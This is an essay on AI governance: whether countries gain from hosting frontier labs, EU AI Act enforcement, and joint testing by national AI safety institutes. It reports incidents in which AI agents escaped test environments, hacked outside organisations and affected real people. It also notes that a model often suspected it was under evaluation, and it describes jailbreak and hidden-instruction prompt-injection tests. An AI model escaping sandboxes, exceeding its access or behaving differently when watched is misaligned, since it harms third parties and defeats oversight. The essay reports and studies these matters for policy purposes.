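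A complete move would have put Anthropic under a government with strong powers of its own. In early 2025 Britain reportedly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups, and Apple responded by withdrawing its strongest backup encryption from British users. Defence ministries elsewhere want AI too. Chatham House's paper on the AI market describes a worldwide trend towards "patriotic tech", in which AI companies and armed forces grow more dependent on each other. A lab in London or Paris could face demands much like the Pentagon's, and since it would still need American chips, it might have to satisfy two governments.

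Even so, having labs under different governments has some value. A British minister and an American defence secretary are unlikely to make the same unreasonable demand at the same time, so a lab in one country could probably keep a safety rule that a lab in the other had to drop. This helps customers who want a model with that rule, but the government that demanded the change could still use a model without it.

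### Whether more labs would try different safety methods

Nobody knows how to make very advanced AI safe, so it makes sense to try several approaches. If all labs relied on one method with a hidden flaw, they could all fail together. But frontier labs train similar models on much of the same internet text and learn much from one another. K2 Think, an Abu Dhabi model built on a Chinese one from Alibaba, may well have some of the same flaws.

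Similarity quickly reduces the value of extra labs. Suppose n labs each estimate how dangerous a model is, with errors of the same typical size, and ρ is the correlation between any two labs' errors. Their average is then as reliable as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

fully independent labs. If ρ is 0.5, five labs are worth about 1.7 independent ones, and no number of labs is worth more than two.

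How similar today's models really are is harder to establish. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. That seems very high, but much of it could come from the way the study measures error, which is the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't). The outcome is the same for every model, so it pushes their errors in the same direction. Suppose two forecasters each pick a random number between 0 and 1 for events that happen half the time. The outcome has a variance of 1/4 and each forecast has a variance of 1/12, so their errors correlate at

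(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75,

although the forecasters have nothing in common. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, raises a related problem. Models also agree because some questions are easy and others are hard, so whether they agree too much depends on the baseline.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) is better evidence, because it measures how much models agree beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. It finds that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that question difficulty explains little of this trend. If the trend continues, using one lab's model to check another's will become less reliable just as people depend on it more. The study also suggests that a different architecture may not be enough to make models' mistakes differ again. A new lab would probably need different data and training goals as well. This makes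 EFAI's interest in alternatives to large language models more promising for safety than another European chatbot would be.

These studies compare models' answers, which is only indirect evidence about safety methods. Two labs could have models with similar blind spots and still test them in different ways. Labs in different countries won't necessarily use different methods, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can already try three approaches under one government. A foreign government could add variety by paying for safety research that no company would fund. Other labs could learn from a failed method only if the failure was small enough to survive and the lab reported it. A government that saw other countries as rivals might prefer to keep the failure secret.

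### Whether a lab brings a voice in negotiations

A country with a frontier lab would probably have more influence over an AI agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty whose executive council starts with only the United States and China. Other states could join if they had significant power or specific leverage over AI development, but the proposal favours a small number of parties so that the agreement can adapt quickly. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would enforce standards for distinguishing military from civilian AI. A country without a lab, a chip industry or a large market would have little to offer either group.

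However, a lab is only one source of leverage. The Netherlands and South Korea already have some through their role in the chip supply chain, while a new frontier lab would take years to build and might fail. A lab would also let a country wreck a slowdown by continuing development alone. This could get its government a seat on the council, but the council would need that government's consent only because the lab existed.

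Including more countries in negotiations could still improve the terms of an agreement. The United States and China might settle for a deal that protected them from each other and left everyone else without access to advanced AI. Other countries with something to withhold could insist on shared benefits, or on safety tests that neither superpower would have proposed.

### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

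Aviation offers an example of foreign governments correcting a host government's mistake. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air in October 2018 and the other by Ethiopian Airlines on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both accidents, flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor.

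China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 11 March, and the EU, Britain, Australia and Singapore followed the next day. That evening the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) still said it had no basis for a grounding. On 13 March, a few hours after Canada grounded the plane, the FAA did too, citing new satellite data and evidence from the crash site. The FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the aircraft, so it was in a poor position to doubt them.

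The foreign regulators' power came from their markets and airspace. Chinese airlines flew about a quarter of all MAX aircraft, and any country can ban a plane from its airspace. Most of the countries that acted did not make a competing airliner. The EU had Airbus, and China was developing a competitor, but Australia and Singapore had none and grounded the MAX just as effectively.

The MAX's return to service gives more support to the case for labs abroad. Before the plane could fly again, regulators had to judge whether Boeing had fixed it. The EU and Canada carried out their own technical reviews, and together with Brazil they joined the FAA in evaluating the new pilot training. All three have aircraft manufacturers, and their regulators had gained experience by certifying aircraft at home. Any country with a market could ground the plane, but judging the repair took expertise that existed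 mostly in countries where companies built planes.

The precedent has limits. Foreign regulators originally accepted the FAA's certification and intervened only after two crashes. A similar check on AI would come too late if the first serious failure were irreversible. An airliner also has to land in other countries, while a lab can train a dangerous model and use it internally without selling anything abroad. Foreign regulators, including the EU's, can keep the product off their markets, but they can't stop the research. Chatham House also points out that AI has no equivalent of aviation's binding international treaties.

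### Regulators and testers instead of labs

A country may be able to check frontier AI without building a lab, just as Australia could ground an aircraft without building one. British and American tests of the Chinese model Kimi K3 suggest this is possible. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the model completed a full simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

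Testers are also cheaper than a lab and don't add a competitor to the race. Britain's institute runs on less than a third of EFAI's annual cash, and even EFAI will be far from the frontier. To protect against another cut-off, Woodward and Rogoyski recommend negotiating guarantees of access, running models on domestic computers and keeping open-weight models as a backup. They think only a handful of states could train models as fast as the leaders.

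Testers without a lab have two weaknesses. They need skilled engineers, who mostly learn their trade at labs, although a government can hire them away, as Britain has done. They also need access to models, and the government hosting the lab can withdraw it. The June order applied to any foreign person, so on its terms it would have shut out foreign government testers unless the US government licensed them. A government with a large market could reduce this risk by barring companies from selling a model there until the government's own testers had examined it.

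Testers could document that one government's AI was far ahead of everyone else's, but they could not counter the power this gave it. A country that wanted to resist that government would need a lab close to the frontier or some other form of power, and the labs that middle powers are now funding are too far behind to help.

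## How hosting a lab changes a government's willingness to regulate

A government that founds or attracts a frontier lab may become a stricter regulator because it gains direct power over the lab. It can summon the lab's managers, search its offices and halt its training runs, while a country that only buys AI can do little more than close its market. The host can also hire engineers from the lab as regulators.

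The opposite prediction is that hosting a lab makes a government more lenient. The lab becomes a national champion, a company whose success the government treats as its own, and ministers who have spent public money on it are reluctant to slow it down. If the lab is behind, loosening the rules is also an easy way to help it catch up.

A toy calculation shows how strong the pull towards leniency could be. Suppose a safety rule would spare the world harm worth R and cost a lab profits worth C. The world gains if R is larger than C. A government that counts only its own residents gains if

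hR > pC,

where h is its country's share of the harm and p is its share of the profits. France has about 0.8 percent of the world's people. If the harm falls evenly on everyone and half of the profits stay in France, R must be more than 62.5 times C before France wants the rule. For the United States, with about 4 percent of the world's people and the same share of profits, the figure is 12.5, and for the EU as a whole it is about 9. A country without a lab has almost no profits to lose, although it would count what its users lose. So small hosts should be the most protective, and a regulator for the whole EU should be less protective than its member states.

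### The fight over foundation models in 2023

In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for binding duties on all foundation models. Its talks with the member states broke down on 9 November at a meeting of a technical working group. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), some participants opposed any regulation of these models, and the Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early. The firm attributes this to a sudden reversal, particularly by Germany, France and Italy, under pressure from AI companies such as France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha.

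France, Germany and Italy then wrote a joint paper, obtained by Table.Media (*AI Act*, 2023), that proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* reports that there would be no sanctions at first. Under the proposal, the law would have covered high-risk applications such as ChatGPT but not the underlying GPT-4 model, according to Fortune (2023). Fortune also describes the German government as an enthusiastic champion of Aleph Alpha and reports that Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder and former French digital minister, led Mistral's lobbying.

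This fits well with the prediction that hosting a lab makes a government more lenient. But Italy had no lab as prominent as Mistral or Aleph Alpha, so protecting a national champion can't be the whole explanation.

The three governments lost on their main demand in December 2023, when negotiators agreed on binding duties backed by fines. But they won a large role for codes of practice, lighter duties for most open models, and a high threshold (10^25 training operations) for the strictest rules, which apply to models with systemic risk. GPT-4 was one of the few models above that threshold at the time, while Mistral's and Aleph Alpha's models were well below it. The concessions France and Germany won therefore mainly benefited labs of the size they hosted.

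Neither company stayed the independent European champion its government had defended. Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft in February 2024, which annoyed some members of the European Parliament, and later that year Aleph Alpha moved away from building large general models.

### How the EU now enforces its law

The EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Every developer must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. For developers of models with systemic risk, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* lists further duties on testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security. Their testing must include deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave, and they must protect the hardware as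 well as the model.

A developer can show that it complies by signing the code of practice. Euronews (2025) counted 26 early signatories, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* also lists Anthropic. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, and TechInformed found no Chinese companies among the early signatories. Every developer that offers models in Europe must obey the law, but those that don't sign the code must show compliance in some other way.

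The Commission could not punish anyone for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to examine models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). OpenAI expected to take in $13 billion in 2025, and 3 percent of that would be $390 million, less than it spent in a week that year, so losing the European market would hurt it far more than a fine. The AI Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

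The first test came from accidents at two American labs in the summer of 2026. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the EU's AI Office. The office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited in *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026). In November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Formal cases could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026).

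The EU has relaxed other parts of the law. Its digital omnibus, a package of amendments, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. It postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside products such as medical devices and toys to August 2028. The duties on general-purpose models stayed on schedule, the National Law Review notes. The omnibus also extended some small-company exemptions to slightly larger companies, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*. But it tightened the law in other ways, banning some uses of AI and expanding the AI Office's role in enforcement, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains.

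The Commission justified the delays partly by pointing out that the technical standards weren't ready. But the delayed rules would have burdened thousands of European companies, while the strictest rules for general-purpose models mostly affect American labs. The EU seems most willing to regulate when foreign companies' profits are at stake. A better test will come when the AI Office has to hold back a European model that a member state has paid for.

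### Rules in other places that host labs

Most efforts to manage AI risk are still voluntary, and only a few jurisdictions have begun to write them into law (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026). The table compares the main rules for developers of frontier models.

| Jurisdiction | Main rule | Duties on frontier developers | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Act, duties since August 2025 | Test models, reduce risks, report incidents, keep models secure | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
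| South Korea | AI Basic Act, January 2026 | Assess and reduce risks, monitor incidents, report to the ministry | 30 million won (about $22,000) |
| Japan | AI promotion law, fully in force since September 2025 | Cooperate with government measures | None |
| Britain | No AI law, though the government promised one in July 2024 | None specific to frontier AI | None |
| UAE | No general AI law, but a charter of principles from 2024 | None specific to frontier AI | None |
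| China | Generative AI measures, August 2023 | Pass a security assessment and register algorithms before offering many public services | Suspension of the service |
| California | SB 53, January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents, manage risks from internal use | $1 million per violation |

South Korea has a binding law, but it's lenient towards the labs the country hosts. The threshold for its safety duties is ten times the EU's and probably leaves out every Korean model. The government can fine a developer for breaching these duties only if the developer ignores an order to correct the problem, and it promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines. Foreign companies above a certain size must appoint a local representative, so the law applies to them too.

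Japan chose promotion from the start, although its government can investigate harmful uses of AI and give advice.

Hosting Google DeepMind has helped Britain learn how to test AI models, but it hasn't led the government to make testing compulsory. Britain has more expertise than most host countries and a well-staffed safety institute, but it has little AI law, and labs submit their models to the institute for testing voluntarily. In July 2024 the government promised to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill, partly to stay in line with the Trump administration.

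The UAE hardly needs a law, because its rulers can privately instruct the labs they own.

China combines binding rules with generous support, including a state AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion) set up in 2025. It also softened its rules when it wanted the industry to grow. An April 2023 draft would have made developers guarantee that their training data was accurate. The final version, published three months later, required them to take effective steps to improve its quality, and exempted research and services that companies don't offer to the Chinese public. Control over political content remained strict. So a state can support its labs and still regulate them firmly, but it will probably be strictest about dangers to itself.

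### How the EU can bind labs it does not host

A government with a big market can regulate foreign companies without hosting any of them. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect in 2012. It works when the market is too valuable for companies to leave and the regulator is capable and strict. The rules spread worldwide when companies find it cheaper to follow them everywhere than to make a separate product for Europe. The EU designed the AI Act to work this way by also covering foreign developers who sell into Europe.

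Some AI rules are hard to confine to one region. A lab that protects a model's weights well enough to satisfy the EU has protected them for everyone, and it needs to test the model for dangerous skills only once. Other rules are easy to confine, such as those a lab can meet by blocking a feature for users in Europe.

The size of the market also limits how much a regulator can demand. Suppose Europe provides 20 percent of a lab's profits. The lab would obey a worldwide rule that cost it 5 percent of its profits, but it would earn more by leaving Europe if the rule cost 30 percent. Testing and security probably cost much less than the European market is worth, but a long pause that let rivals overtake the lab could cost more. The EU can therefore spread its safety tests abroad, but it probably can't impose a slowdown on foreign labs by itself.

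Companies sometimes withhold products from a market. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because of regulatory uncertainty. This kept the models from European customers but did not make them safer elsewhere.

### Models that stay inside the company

The Brussels effect is weakest when a lab uses a model only for its own work. The Act does not clearly say whether it covers such models, according to Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*. The argument that it does has several steps:

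- The Act applies to a general-purpose model once its developer places it on the EU market.
- A developer who builds the model into its own AI system and puts that system into service counts as having placed the model on the market.
- Putting a system into service includes supplying it for the developer's own use in the Union.
- The law makes an exception for some purely internal processes, but the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) excludes models with systemic risk from that exception.

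However, the Act exempts scientific research and testing before release. Pistillo concludes that the Act could cover a company's internal use of a model unless the model serves only scientific research, but that it arguably doesn't cover testing before internal use begins.

The accident at Hugging Face falls into this gap. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) points out that, according to OpenAI's own report, a research model used only internally had the broadest confirmed role. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes the Commission as saying that developers' duties last "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". But lawyers quoted in the press disagree about whether the AI Office can use its powers when a model has not reached the market. Soares also reports that OpenAI failed to file a required report on an earlier escape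 in May.

The gap matters because labs often have better models than they sell. METR found in early 2026 that internal models were about two months ahead of public ones on average, and OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. If AI starts to automate AI research, labs may have the most reason to keep their most dangerous models to themselves.

Hosting a lab would help the EU regulate models that the lab uses only internally. An American lab that let only its staff in California use a model, and sent none of the output to Europe, would have a good argument that the Act did not apply. A lab using the same model in Paris would be using it in the Union, though it could still claim the research exemption. The EU would have to narrow that exemption to get the full benefit of hosting.

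California, where many of the leading American labs are based, is the best example of a host regulating something that a regulator in a distant market might not reach. Its law SB 53 requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

### Threats to leave

Forum shopping means choosing the jurisdiction with the most convenient rules. A lab can do this by moving, or by threatening to move until the government gives in.

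The clearest threat by a frontier lab to leave over regulation came in May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might pull out of the EU if it could not comply with the coming AI Act. Two days later he said OpenAI had no plans to leave, and it has since signed the EU's code of practice. OpenAI's headquarters were never in Europe, so Altman was threatening to give up a market rather than move its headquarters.

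In August 2024 OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, arguing that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month and noted in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He gave other reasons too, so it's hard to know how much OpenAI's argument mattered. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which asks less of developers. California's experience supports both the prediction that hosting labs weakens a government's rules and the prediction that it makes regulation more likely, because the state passed a weaker law than the one Newsom vetoed but was still one of the first places to regulate frontier labs.

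No frontier lab appears to have moved its headquarters to escape safety rules. The AI agent company Manus moved from China to Singapore in 2025, but it did not train frontier models, and access to foreign investment and chips probably mattered more than safety law. Moving is expensive because a lab needs researchers, chips and electricity in the new country. Moving also achieves little if the old country is a big market whose law still applies to labs that sell there from abroad.

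Spreading labs across more countries would make their threats to leave more believable. Today a lab that left the United States would struggle to find enough computing power. If several countries had large data centres and experienced researchers, a lab would have alternatives, and those countries' governments might compete to offer it lighter rules. Britain's invitation to Anthropic shows that governments are willing to court labs, although Anthropic was in trouble at the time for keeping its safety rules.

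### When one country's deregulation justifies the next

Governments can also loosen their rules even when no company threatens to leave. The usual argument is that a strict country will fall behind a lax one, so when one government loosens its rules, others have a reason to follow. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) traces this reasoning through recent American and Chinese policy. In 2025, for example, supporters of a proposed ten-year federal ban on state AI laws warned that the United States would otherwise lose the race to China. Congress didn't pass the ban.

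How far such a chain goes depends on how strongly governments react. Suppose two governments each loosen their rules by half as much as the other just did. If one starts by cutting one unit of strictness, their combined cuts are 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, or 2 units. If each instead cuts nine-tenths as much as the other just did, the total is 10 units. If each matches the other's cuts in full, they continue until no rules are left.

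Abiri argues that governments should refuse to take part, for three reasons. Leads in AI don't last, as Arbel and Tokson also argue. Good rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty about what the law will allow. And weaker oversight makes every country less secure, because it makes cyberattacks and biological attacks easier to carry out.

The point about short leads is probably right today, but the article's evidence for it is weak. It cites a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese models from nine to two percent, and such percentages depend on an arbitrary scale. Epoch AI's finding that no model since GPT-4 has led for much more than three months is better evidence. Fast diffusion also weakens the case for deregulating to catch up, because followers can learn from the leader anyway. But short leads would matter much more if AI research sped up as sharply as Gan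 assumes.

The claim that good rules burden companies little is plausible for testing, incident reports and security, but much less so for rules that limit the pace of AI development, which improve safety by slowing labs down. A country that slows its labs when others don't puts them at a disadvantage, so governments face real pressure to drop these rules and need an agreement with each other to escape it.

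So far the chain reaction looks weaker than the argument implies. The Trump administration revoked the previous government's main AI safety order in January 2025. Britain then delayed its AI bill, but South Korea let its law take effect a year later, California passed SB 53, and the EU started enforcing its rules for frontier models on time. Still, most of these governments were regulating labs much bigger than any they host, and fear of losing its labs limited California. If more countries acquire labs worth protecting, more of them may look to the most lenient host when they set their rules. Governments would find it easier to agree on a common minimum standard before that happens.

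## What the network of national AI safety institutes can coordinate

A common minimum standard works only if governments that test the same model get the same result. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links safety institutes and similar government offices, is the main group working on making results consistent. Its members have learned much about how to run such tests. But the network has no power over any lab, and its members' access to the newest models depends mostly on the companies and the American government.

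### Ten members and a new name

The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. They adopted its current name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and Britain became coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the speed of AI development.

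The network's new name leaves out the word "safety". Two leading members had already dropped it from their own names that year. Britain's institute became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and the American one, part of the standards agency NIST, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists CAISI's aims in the network as promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering "authoritarian influence".

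Those aims leave little room for China, which is not a member although its labs are the closest behind the American ones. India, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are also absent from the member list UK AISI published in July 2026. Germany, a founder of EFAI, takes part only through the EU. Some cooperation happens outside the network. UK AISI announced separate agreements with Australia in May 2026 and with Germany in June.

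### One model and three sets of scores

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B. They chose easy public benchmarks to compare their testing methods, not to learn anything new about Llama. *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2024) reports the results.

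| Team | School mathematics, first result | School mathematics, after corrections | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9 | 96.2 | 77.5 |
| Britain | 94.8 | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 96.4 | 82.7 |

For the mathematics test, all three teams gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Their first scores still differed by up to 6.5 points. When they compared code and logs, they found that their software extracted answers from the model's text differently and set different limits on the length of its reasoning. Fixing these differences brought Singapore's score almost level with the American one.

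The reading test included questions that the text could not answer, to see whether the model would make something up. Its score, called F1, combines precision (P, how much of what the model gives is right) with recall (R, how much of the right answer it gives):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The American team wrote detailed instructions and had the model reason before answering, while the other two teams used basic instructions. The American score was 9.4 points higher than the British one, a difference too large to be due to chance, since the two teams reported margins of error of 0.3 and 0.4 points.

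Both scores are valid. The British score shows how the model does with little help, and the American one is closer to the best it can do. For dangerous skills the American score is usually more important, because a determined attacker would also try to improve the instructions. An international rule restricting every model that scored above 80 would have restricted Llama if it used the American team's score, but not if it used either of the other two teams' scores.

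### Safeguards in ten languages

In early 2025, Singapore led a second exercise on whether models refuse harmful requests equally well in different languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). Another AI model graded the answers, and then people who knew the language checked them.

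One model gave acceptable answers 85.1 percent of the time on average, and the other 73.7 percent. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in languages other than English. They were weakest against jailbreaking, where at least one of the models gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, though, English did worse than several other languages.

The AI grader disagreed with people in 18.9 percent of Japanese cases, 15 percent of Telugu cases and 10.6 percent of Mandarin cases. It often accepted answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway. An institute that relied on automatic grading would overrate the safety of some models, and it would need speakers of the language to catch the errors.

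Institutes also have to agree on what counts as harm. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian team pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada, so the prompt didn't test for anything illegal there. Governments can probably settle cases like this easily, but they will find it harder to agree on what a model may say about weapons or politics.

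### Tests of AI agents

The third exercise, published in July 2025, covered AI agents equipped with tools. The first part, described in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), concerned fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two models each attempted 156 tasks in nine languages (the earlier ten, minus Cantonese and Malay, plus Hindi). Some tasks were openly criminal, such as finding a fake passport. In others, an innocent request led the agent to a file with hidden instructions to send private data to a stranger.

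The agents behaved safely much less often than the chatbots had. The larger model passed 46 percent of tasks on average, ranging from 33 to 57 percent across languages, and the smaller one passed 23 percent. With 156 tasks, a pass rate of 46 percent has a margin of error of about eight points either way, so many of the differences between languages could be due to chance. The AI graders disagreed with people even more than before, in 15 to 41 percent of cases depending on the grader and the language.

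A model can also score well on a safety test because it lacks skill. The Canadian team found that the smaller model leaked sensitive information less often in Farsi than in English. They think this was because it was worse at following the hidden Farsi instructions, and they expect such models to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable. A government that relaxed its rules because of that test would be making a mistake.

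The British, EU and Australian institutes ran the second part, on hacking. They gave two open models 119 puzzles from two benchmarks and varied one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark affected the results most, while rewording the instructions or removing one tool had no significant effect. Doubling the amount of text an agent could use barely helped.

Faults in the tests also affected the results. A search of the logs found signs of technical faults in 13 percent of one model's failures and 40 percent of the other's. In one puzzle, the instructions named a file that did not exist, which caused four failures in ten attempts. Mistakes like these make a model look less dangerous than it is. A second institute may notice what the first missed, which is a good reason to test jointly even when every institute is competent.

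The two 2025 exercises were the network's largest published tests. The United States, where the leading labs are based, is not listed as a participant in either, although the hacking teams used CAISI's version of one benchmark. The reports on the three exercises do not mention testing any unreleased frontier model.

### The first guidance document

In February 2026 the network's members published the points they agreed on. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, they agreed that evaluators should explain their methods, report how uncertain their results are, and write conclusions that non-specialists can understand. They had not agreed on how much evaluators should disclose, since a detailed report on a dangerous ability can help others reproduce it. The Canadian institute has since argued that evaluators should be open about an evaluation's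 purpose and method but keep sensitive test questions and successful jailbreaks secret.

The network's first full guidance followed in July, when members met in Seoul, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). It is mainly for outside evaluators, such as companies that test models for a client. International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* addresses the problem from the 2024 reading test. It says evaluators should always score answers in the same way, but may give each model different instructions to find out the best it can do. It also says they should record every change and compare automatic grades with human ones on a sample.

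The guidance is good, but it covers only automated tests of what a model can do, which are a small part of safety testing. It leaves out tests of safeguards, of agents and of how a model tends to behave, and it doesn't cover how to interpret results. So it helps two institutes agree on a score but not judge whether that score means the model is dangerous. The network tested both safeguards and agents before it was refocused and renamed in 2025, so the change seems to have narrowed its work. Members plan to turn to agents next.

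The guidance also came 20 months after the network was founded. At Epoch AI's figure of 14 points a year, the frontier advanced by about 23 points in that time.

### Who gets to test a model before release

Institutes can test open-weight models without permission, but they need the developer to give them access to unreleased models. UK AISI has had unusually good access. It studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In late 2024, the UK and American institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. Both companies took part voluntarily.

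The British tests have produced warnings that other governments and labs could use. On 4 August 2026 UK AISI reported on a test in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had switched off the safeguards against hacking and left the model connected to the internet, as was their normal practice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 attempts the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. UK AISI no longer connects such tests to the internet by default. Both organisations published separate investigations in October. The incident was a warning about testing as well as about the model, since such accidents could happen in more places if more institutes ran powerful models without safeguards.

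A month later, Britain began to lose access to models before their release. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in early September after giving it only to American organisations for testing. This was the first time Anthropic had bypassed UK AISI, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). UK AISI did test OpenAI's Astra the same week.

The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their next models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A senior official explained that "they're American companies". The White House also wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, according to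 Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). That is a reasonable concern if a model can find flaws in those systems, but British systems may have the same flaws.

The White House reversed its position within about three weeks. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), American developers can again give Britain early access to their models without upsetting the administration. UK AISI has since published results from a pre-release version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2. In 96 percent of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as intended). UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. A model may behave better when it suspects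 it is being tested, so early access is becoming less informative.

METR, an American charity, had early access to one Anthropic model while the White House was asking the company to withhold other models from testers in the British government, an ally. METR had written up its observations on an early version of Mythos 5.2 by 23 September, the day before Politico reported the White House request. METR worked under an unpaid agreement, and Anthropic could review and edit the published summary (METR, 2026).

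American officials get models first, but mostly without a legal right to them. A June 2026 order created a voluntary review of up to 30 days and gave the government no power to approve or block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The administration still has considerable influence. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The government finalised its testing framework in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared. Other members of the network therefore can't check whether an American review covers the dangers they care about.

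The EU is in the opposite position. It has strong legal powers, though perhaps not over unreleased models, but weak practical access. The Commission confirmed that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Mythos 5 by September 2026 (The News International, *EU cybersecurity agency granted access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model for testing*, 2026). By then, American customers had been using the model for about three months.

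### Whether a domestic lab helps an institute

The British institute's record suggests that an institute can become good at testing by working on foreign labs' models. Its best-known work is on models from two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. Google DeepMind's presence in London has helped, but money and an early start have probably mattered more. The British institute gets about £50 million a year. Canada announced C$50 million over five years for its own in 2024, about a ninth as much per year, and Australia has set aside A$29.9 million. Hosting the leading labs doesn't guarantee a large budget, since Congress provided up to $10 million for the American institute in 2024.

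Countries without a frontier lab can still contribute to joint tests. Australia drew on its national science agency, a university and several small research organisations, according to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks, and its testers could judge answers in Kiswahili, which few people at an American lab can do.

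Hosting a lab clearly gives a country priority in testing that lab's models. The American government could delay Britain's tests with a request, but Britain could not delay American tests in the same way because Anthropic and OpenAI don't depend on its permission. An institute without a domestic lab needs the goodwill of both the company and the host government, unless its country's market is big enough for its own government to make testing a condition of sale.

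### China's counterpart

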